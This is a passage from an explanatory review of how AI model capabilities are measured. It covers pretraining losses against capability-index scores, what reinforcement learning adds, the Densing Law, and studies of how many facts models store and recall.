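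The scales do not completely separate knowledge from reasoning. A question that requires level 4 in both natural science and logic counts towards both abilities, because neither demand is higher. A model that improves only in logic will answer more of these questions correctly, so it will also appear to know more science. The difference between large models and reasoning models is more convincing because it appears despite this overlap.

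ADeLe would also need harder questions to measure the models of 2026. OpenAI's o1 already answered 84.3% of the collection correctly, and the best models often succeeded even at the highest level.

A deeper problem is that the ratings describe only the question, so a logic problem counts as reasoning even for a model that has stored its solution. The scale for unusual questions is meant to catch such cases, but GPT-4o rated the questions without access to any model's training data, so its ratings were only guesses about which ones a model had already seen.

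## What pretraining and reinforcement learning each added

Developers build a model in two main stages, pretraining and post-training, so researchers can also ask how much each stage added. If two models have equally good base models and one scores higher, the difference comes from post-training or from the computation used while answering. If the base model itself has improved, its pretraining loss should be lower. Measuring what each stage added does not separate knowledge from reasoning, but it has become much easier since OpenAI published its pretraining losses on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4.

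### Equal losses, unequal scores

Anthropic's figures come from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) compares losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives a selection of the numbers from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart).

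| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
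| Anthropic's internal model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only losses from the same company are comparable, because each company uses its own text and its own units.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict OpenAI's code almost equally well. Losses of 0.904 and 0.902 mean that the base model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 40.5% and 40.6%, respectively. Yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI probably built all three on the same base model or closely related ones, so extra facts from pretraining can explain very little of the gain. The main changes were RL and the long written reasoning that RL taught the models to use.

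With GPT-4.5, OpenAI instead improved the base model, without training it to write out long reasoning. GPT-4.5 scored 41.6%, 10 points higher than GPT-4o and 12 points lower than o3. Some of the 10-point gain may come from ordinary improvements in post-training, since GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a given loss sets a rough minimum for a model's ability but no maximum.

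OpenAI's next steps fit this comparison. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Yet GPT-4.5 scores 4 points higher on AECI, so a single index can hide a weakness in the field a company cares about most. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI then used less pretraining computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

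Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss, but their scores rose by 10.5 points in eight months. Most of that rise came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length in writing before it answered. Loss and score were still only loosely related in 2026. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, and Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points with a loss 0.011 lower.

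*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model Claude Mythos Preview, points out that Anthropic includes internal benchmarks in its index, AECI, so its scores don't match the public ones. Fable 5, for example, scores 169.9 on AECI and 162 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public could use them. This difference affects comparisons between the companies much more than the comparison of o3 with GPT-4o.

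The two models had equal loss, but OpenAI measures loss on code, and models that predict code equally well could still differ in how much biology they know. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that post-training raised o3's score, but weaker evidence that the two models had stored the same facts.

### The arrival of reasoning models

If RL added this much, progress should have sped up when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability, using data up to a certain date, and compared their errors in predicting the next six months. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, described three of the measures best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

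The three measures were Epoch AI's index, a combined score on several mathematics tests, and the time horizon from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It consists of machine-learning problems that a model must solve with at most five code submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training hasn't focused on such conditions. If that is right, RL mostly taught methods for the tasks it covered, because a general improvement in reasoning should have helped on WeirdML too. The evidence is limited, though. Only about a year of WeirdML results predates the reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily go unnoticed. The three measures that did accelerate consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where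 a computer can check answers and RL is easiest to apply.

The timing is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in the index to April 2024, after which progress was 90% faster, and the change in time horizons to October 2024, after which progress was 40% faster. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so reasoning models can't have caused a change in April, though the estimate may be off by some months. Developers increased RL, written reasoning and the computation spent on each answer at about the same time, and Epoch AI does not try to separate their effects.

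According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes on the forum LessWrong, separate trends for each company show that only OpenAI accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. The writer asks whether Anthropic was getting the same one-time gain from RL, only later. Many others credit AI coding agents, which were helping with the research by then.

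Better base models may also have helped, since Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026. The size of the speed-up also depends heavily on where one places the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Anthropic's own estimates, in which growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a break at the next model, Opus 4.6.

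### A regression on open-weight models

Kaplan chose his pairs of models to argue against OpenAI's proposed loss-based limits on training. A fairer estimate would use every suitable model. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) did this with 19 open-weight reasoning models. Anyone can download their parameters, so Ivanov could measure their losses himself. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

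Ivanov fitted the equation

score = a + b × loss + c × release date,

where the score is the one on Epoch AI's index. Suppose two models have the same loss and one came out a year after the other. The equation predicts that the newer one will score c points higher, and the best fit puts c at 6.9. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Progress at fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast as progress overall.

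The regression can separate the effect of time from that of loss because the models vary in size. If they had all been equally large, newer models would nearly always have had lower losses. But a small model from 2026 may predict text only as well as a large one from 2025, and any difference in their scores then counts towards c. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

The error bars are wide. The 95% interval for the 6.9 points runs from 4.8 to 9.0, and once Ivanov includes the uncertainty in the overall trend, the share could be from 35% to 75%. His result hardly changes with simple variations of the method. It changes more when he uses models from only one developer, although 52% is always within the error bars.

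The 13.3 points describe only the record-setting models, while the 6.9 points describe all 19, so the remaining 48% doesn't measure the contribution of pretraining. The gain at fixed loss includes the effects of RL, but also those of longer written reasoning, better choices of post-training data, and any increase in contamination. Some developers train on answers written by stronger models, as DeepSeek did for its small distilled models, which would also raise scores without lowering the loss.

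Ivanov says his result may not apply to closed models, and Kaplan's figures give that doubt some support. From GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose by 22 points in eleven months at almost constant loss, or about 24 points a year. From Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, it rose at about 16 points a year. Both rates are far above 6.9 points a year. The most likely reason is that these pairs span the introduction of written reasoning, whereas all of Ivanov's models already had it, so his regression estimates how fast post-training kept improving after that jump.

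### The fall in loss since early 2026

The GPT-4o and o3 comparison comes from a period when OpenAI's pretraining barely improved. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses and found that the best breakpoint was February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the drop from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than six years.

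The factor of seven is uncertain because only a few models came out after the break. Machine Heart reports a range of about 4 to 10. An unreleased model from November, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, has an even lower loss of 0.732.

One possible cause is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research itself. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary cause, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that about five or six months separate Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to apply its accumulated ideas and then use computing power that it couldn't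 exploit before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis that others must beat.

Anthropic's losses support gw's explanation. They fell by 20%, from 0.313 to 0.250, between March 2023 and April 2026, while OpenAI's hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's loss then fell about twice as fast, reaching 0.225 with its best internal model in November 2026. If AI assistance had transformed pretraining research everywhere, one would expect a sharper change at Anthropic too. OpenAI's curve looks much like that of a company that had fallen behind and was catching up.

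Pachocki also seems to expect AI's largest effect on pretraining to come in the future. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. This is compatible with AI making smaller contributions in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection, that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artifact of how the company measured it. The held-out text is code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code. A newer model could then predict code much better without having improved as much at anything else. Ivanov's data are evidence against a large effect. He measured losses on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all published after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and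 his estimate barely depended on which kind he used. But none of his 19 models came from OpenAI, which could have shifted its training towards code more than these developers did.

Mowshowitz raises two more concerns on Don't Worry About the Vase. OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of text. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If a model's total loss on a passage of code is 273, its loss per token is 0.91 when the passage is cut into 300 tokens and 1.01 when it is cut into 270 longer ones, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Such a change could hide real progress between 2023 and 2024 and make the later acceleration look too large, but it could not by itself produce the drop in 2026.

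Machine Heart notes that the capabilities index did not speed up by anything like a factor of seven. A rough calculation with Kaplan's figures shows that the number of index points gained for a given drop in loss is unstable. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, even without any improvement in RL, but the index rose by only 27. The loss on code may overstate how much the base models improved, or equal drops in loss may add fewer points at the top of the index.

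A steady average can also hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Those models had more RL as well as better pretraining, so the threshold reflects both.

### Where better base models come from

More computation, better training methods or better text can each lower the loss. Computation alone is unlikely to explain the recent gains. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Kaplan adds that methods have improved so quickly that the size of a training run is now a much poorer guide than the loss to what a model can do.

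Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of training text from that of methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and a public model recipe, meaning the network's design, the optimizer and the training settings. They trained small models on combinations of text and recipe from different years. The earliest combination paired the design of GPT-2 with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collections draw on the whole web, filtered with programs trained to predict which pages will improve a model.

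Patel and Han compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Loss would have been a poor measure because a model best predicts text that resembles its training data. With 2025 data, a model needed a twelfth of the computation to reach the same score as with 2019 data. Newer recipes reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were largely independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 66% of that gain and recipes for 34%.

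Better data can teach a model methods as well as facts. For example, a web page that explains how to solve equations adds procedural knowledge. A filter that selects for good test results may also favour pages that resemble the tests, and a benchmark of easy multiple-choice questions probably rewards recall more than long reasoning. The 66% figure therefore supports the view that pretraining gains depend on what models read, but it doesn't show whether they learned facts or methods from it.

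The main limit of Patel and Han's experiment is its scale. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, perhaps millions of times less than a frontier developer uses. They expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have room for nearly everything. Recipes may matter more than the factor of 3.7 suggests, because much of the work on them has gone into keeping very large training runs from failing, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't measure.

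### What models solve without written steps

If pretraining supplied only knowledge, a better base model would recall more but would be no better at problems that take several steps. Researchers can test this by making a model answer immediately, with no written reasoning. A language model passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it answers. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 + 9 can write 408 and then add 9 if it is allowed to reason in writing, but it must do both steps internally if it has to answer immediately.

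In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave models competition mathematics problems to answer without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that would take a typical contestant about 3.5 minutes, and this time horizon had doubled roughly every nine months. Greenblatt had no human timings, so he used Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long each problem would take a person. If those estimates were all off by the same factor, the 3.5 minutes would change but the doubling time would not. Some answers could also come from memory, but recalling a stored fact isn't enough to solve a new problem of this kind.

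OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. According to Machine Heart, Kaplan accepts that models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls.

These results are evidence that pretraining adds more than knowledge. Raschka's view that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training gives access to it does not obviously account for better calculation inside the network. Pretraining may well teach this calculation because it helps with prediction. For example, the next line of a program often depends on the value of a variable several lines earlier, and a model that can work out that value will predict the line better.

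RL and written reasoning, by contrast, barely change the loss. Pachocki reports that letting a model reason in writing does not reduce its perplexity, even though it helps greatly with hard problems. Loss therefore measures some of a model's reasoning ability but can miss a large part of it.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Critics of the claim that RL adds reasoning argue that it only makes a model more likely to use solutions that its base model could already produce. To test this, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

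Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on a test every time it tries. It scores 1% with one attempt per problem and 92% with 256. Suppose that after RL the model has a 90% chance of solving half of the problems and never solves the others. It now scores 45% with one attempt but only 50% with 256. RL has made the model far more useful, but it has also halved the number of problems the model can solve at all.

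*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The base models also gave a high probability to the RL-trained models' solutions. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, did extend the range of problems that a model could solve.

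Lucky guesses may explain a good part of the result on the AIME competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. But they can't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions to hard problems by hand and found that most of those problems had at least one valid solution. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a random guess almost never passes the tests.

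Wen and colleagues (2025) made the objection precise in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* by counting an attempt only if both the answer and the steps were correct. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even with many attempts. However, another language model judged the steps, and it may have graded the tidy solutions that RL produces more leniently.

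*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, argues that earlier experiments stopped too soon. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, which included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. On some puzzles, the starting model failed at every attempt and the trained one succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On tasks it already did well, training did little or nothing to widen the range of problems it could solve. This is good evidence that RL can do more than select solutions the model could already produce. But the model was very small, and it may have failed some puzzles at first because it didn't understand their format.

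These results conflict less than they seem to. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained small models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had contained. When the practice problems were slightly harder than those the models could already solve, RL extended the range of problems they could solve. It added little when the practice problems were too easy or far too hard. RL could also help the models apply a skill in a new setting, but only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting.

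The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. If a solution has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, the model completes the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time. The base model could already produce every step, and would have produced the whole solution with enough attempts, but the ability is new to anyone who uses the model.

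This kind of gain requires no new facts, and it can explain why o3 scores so much higher than GPT-4o with the same loss. It counts as better reasoning, rather than procedural knowledge, if the steps also become more reliable on problems unlike those in training. All these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, and outsiders can't repeat them at that scale on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because neither company releases its base models.

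## Stored facts: how many a model holds and how it recalls them

RL can raise a model's scores without adding facts, so researchers have to measure separately how many facts a model holds. Factual capacity, the amount of factual information a model can store, depends mainly on its number of parameters. Since 2023, open-weight models of a given size have become much better at science and mathematics tests but hardly any better at recalling obscure facts. This suggests that much of their progress came from something other than stored facts, though the conclusion is less firm because recall itself depends on reasoning.

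### How many facts fit into a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with biographies of invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, turned these details into English sentences and trained models on them. Because the details were random, they could calculate exactly how much information the text contained.

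Recording a choice among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. A birth date, with 67,200 possibilities, takes 16 bits, and a university, with 300, takes about 8. The biographies also gave each person's place of work, but this was always the city of the employer's headquarters. A model can work out the city from the employer, so the city adds no bits for each new person. In total, one person's details take about 47 bits.

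After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the details of roughly four million people. With some further training, the models could also answer questions about these people, so they had not just memorized sentences.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) also cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of 3.6 bits per parameter. In *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize*, they compared a trained model with a reference model that represented the general patterns in the data, and counted only what the trained model had memorized beyond those patterns. The memorized content can include exact wording as well as facts, which may be one reason the estimate is higher.

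A model with 8 billion parameters can thus hold at most about 16 to 29 billion bits, or 2 to 3.6 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters, would be more than enough for the facts in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. They assume that 20.5 billion words of text contain less than 0.7 bits of factual knowledge per word, which is hard to check.

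Real models probably hold much less than the maximum. In the experiments, a model had to train on each fact about 1,000 times to store 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 repetitions it stored only 1. Useless text in the training data reduced capacity even more. When it made up seven eighths of the data, capacity for useful facts repeated 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker similar to a web page's domain name before the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Two models of the same size could therefore hold very different numbers of facts.

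### Obscure questions as a gauge of size

Li's test consists of 1,400 questions whose answers a model can hardly work out by reasoning. For example, if a model has not stored the year a provincial museum opened, reasoning can at best narrow down the possible years. A model that knows only that the year lies within a 500-year span still lacks about 9 bits of information, because log₂ 500 is about 9.

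The questions form seven tiers of 200. Li sorted them using six models of increasing strength, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the weakest model that could answer it, and the last tier holds those that all six got wrong. An easy question asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*. A harder one asks what year National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Many of the hardest ask for a little-known computer scientist's research field and for one of that person's papers, colleagues or employers.

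Li tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. The number of facts a model can hold grows in direct proportion to its size, but accuracy grows only with the logarithm of size, because obscure facts vastly outnumber famous ones. A model ten times as large may hold ten times as many facts and still answer questions only about one tier more obscure.

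Some of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Their accuracy correlated more closely with the total number of parameters than with the number used per token, as one would expect if facts take up capacity wherever they are stored in the network.

### Skills shrink and facts do not

On most other tests, small models have been catching up quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measure this by "capability density" in *Densing Law of LLMs*. A model with 2 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model would with 6 billion has a density of 3. The team estimated how the reference model's score changes with size, using small models they trained themselves and results from larger open models.

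The Densing Law is the finding that the highest density grows exponentially. Among 29 open base models, it doubled about every 3.3 months on five benchmarks of academic knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports a doubling time of 3.5 months for the journal version, which covers 51 models up to April 2025. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 in a year.

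Li checked whether the same is true of obscure facts by fitting accuracy to size and release date for 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. If the Densing Law applied, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 points a year. It rose by about 1.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even at 4 points a year, the upper end of the 95% interval, the size needed for a given score would halve only about every 14 months.

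Li ran the same kind of fit on test scores that developers published for their open models. The table converts his monthly figures to yearly ones.

| Test | Content | Models | Points gained per year at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 93 | 1 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | School and university subjects | 30 | 7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions | 25 | 10 |
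| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 24 |

Li concludes that skills, unlike facts, can be compressed. A method for long division takes up the same space no matter how many problems it solves, but a million unrelated founding years need a million entries.

Models of a fixed size gained 24 points on GPQA but only 1 on recalling rare facts, even though GPQA questions also need scientific knowledge. Most likely, even fairly small models already held much of the necessary science and learned to use it better. Written reasoning became common during this period and probably accounts for a large part of the gain. But developers may also have trained newer models on more questions like those in GPQA, which would add procedural knowledge and semantic duplicates.

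The Densing Law also has weaknesses. It doesn't account for training computation, as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) point out in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on LessWrong. Developers have trained small models on more and more text, so density can rise without better methods. One of the law's five benchmarks is MBPP, and Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's training data. The law also describes only the best models at each date, whereas Li's trend averages over all models. These differences make the exact ratio between the two rates unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

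### Why the trend in facts is flat

Even if facts are incompressible, that alone does not explain why newer models recall no more of them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store everything in English Wikipedia. Yet Qwen 2.5 7B was one of the six models Li used to sort questions into tiers, and by construction it failed nearly all those above the second tier, many of which are about places and institutions with Wikipedia pages. Such a model has probably not run out of room. More likely, most of these facts appeared too rarely in its training data.

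Developers could change that by repeating or marking pages full of obscure facts, but they have little reason to. Few customers need the opening year of a minor bridge, and a search engine can supply it. The flat trend therefore shows only that the methods that improved other skills did not also improve factual recall. Developers might still be able to improve recall at a fixed size if they tried.

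The trend has held up better than any other result in Li's paper. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis on his first dataset. They controlled for differences between developers and between model families, left out the reasoning variants, and removed the open models he had used to sort the questions. The trend stayed close to zero each time.

Refusals could hide some progress, because Li's revised scoring gives no credit for declining to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%, so the newer model may still hold the facts. But Li also found no improvement over time in the first version, which favoured cautious models by deducting a point for each wrong answer. Refusals are therefore unlikely to hide a large gain among the open models.

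Li's estimates of the size of closed models are much weaker. He first estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code set negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to 1.5 trillion, a figure they don't trust either. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, which could be off by about a factor of three in either direction.

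Li, the sole author, replied to their post that his AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no review before publication. He accepted the criticism and cleaned up the questions. The two results relevant here still held when people looking for faults checked them: accuracy increases with model size, and it has not increased over time.

### More parameters or more text

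Training experiments also suggest that facts need more parameters than skills. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. For instance, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens or 200 million parameters on 5 billion.

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to factual questions and programming tasks. At a given budget, the best model for factual questions was larger, and trained on less text, than the best model for programming.

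Their training data contained about three times as much factual text as code, which could have caused the difference. The team therefore varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to 84%. Raising either share shifted the best choice towards larger models. But at equal shares, factual questions still needed more parameters than programming did. The team suggests that facts are harder to compress.

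This experiment has an advantage over Li's comparison because the same people trained all the models in the same way. But the team used programming as a stand-in for reasoning to avoid defining reasoning, and programming relies heavily on procedural knowledge. They also varied the data only at the smallest budget. The result is better evidence about facts and learned methods than about the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

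A small model trained on a lot of text tends to be better at procedures than at facts. Scores for such models can rise from year to year while the number of facts they store stays about the same.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Li's test counts a fact as missing if the model doesn't give it when asked, but a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but fails to produce. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

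The team tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact, without writing out any reasoning. If it usually succeeded at either task, the team counted the fact as encoded, meaning stored in the parameters.

The team then asked the model four questions without showing it the passage. Two followed the order of the original text, such as where Oasis first played, and two reversed it, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk. The team counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

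GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without written reasoning, and 11% or 12% with it. Models trained to reason used written reasoning to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. They recovered far fewer of the facts they had not encoded.

Rare facts were almost as likely as popular ones to be encoded in the model, but they were much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning added 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

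Models also had trouble with reverse questions, which ask for a fact in the opposite order from the text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the text's order and 74% when it reversed that order. With four possible answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model. The models had evidently stored the connection but had trouble recalling it in reverse.

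The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than it is. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one task out of two, but as known only if it succeeds at four out of four. Suppose a model has a 92% chance of passing each of the four questions, independently. It will pass all four only 72% of the time, so it will appear not to know 28% of its facts. In practice the four results are correlated, so the effect is smaller. The passage may also help a model guess answers it never stored, although the team tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

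Still, the separate figures for direct and reverse questions don't use the four-out-of-four rule, and they show many failures. The result also depends on the source, Wikipedia, which is almost certainly in every large model's training data and which developers often include more than once. Models have probably encoded a much smaller share of the facts in less prominent text.

Increasing a model's size improves storage more than recall. The share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% in Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a later summary for general readers by two of the researchers, suggests that further gains in factual accuracy may come less from larger models or more data than from better use of what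 models already hold.

Li found a much smaller benefit from reasoning, which raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with reasoning switched on and off. The effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. Some models refused more questions when they reasoned, and the benefit disappeared in the most obscure tier, where most models probably had nothing to recall. Calderon and colleagues also require consistent answers to four questions, so any gain in consistency from reasoning counts for more in their results.

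### Why writing helps a model remember

Recalling where a band first played requires no intermediate steps, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning users can switch on and off. The parameters stay the same, so any difference must come from what the model does before it answers.

The experiments used two sets of 1,000 factual questions each, and about 90% of the questions in one set needed a single fact. Reasoning raised accuracy on both sets, and the advantage usually persisted or grew when models had up to 100 attempts at each question. In mathematics, by contrast, Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with their RL-trained versions after many attempts. On the factual questions, reasoning produced correct answers that the same model would hardly ever have given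 without it.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from having more tokens to calculate with. The team replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. With its normal reasoning, the model reached 27.9% and 56.9%. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length mattered and not just the switch to reasoning mode. But more filler made the results worse beyond about 2,000 tokens.

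The content of the reasoning also helps, especially over many attempts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong person without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The team then switched reasoning off and gave the model the list without the statement that contained the answer. It again answered correctly. When given meaningless text of the same length instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

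The team calls this factual priming, meaning that recalling related facts makes the wanted fact easier to recall. The model also has to follow a small procedure in this example, listing the kings in order and stopping at the tenth, so recall and reasoning are hard to separate even in a question about one name.

False facts in a model's reasoning make its answer less likely to be correct. On the harder set, the model answered 41.4% of questions correctly when every fact in its written steps was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because difficult questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when the team compared attempts at the same question.

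OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 65.4% on Li's questions and its o3 scored 76.9%, although the two had almost the same pretraining loss on code. Reasoning may have helped o3 recall facts that GPT-4o also held, but it is at least as likely that o3's base model had stored more facts. The 11.5-point difference is much larger than the average benefit of reasoning on this test, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, scored 77.2%.

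### Supplying the facts

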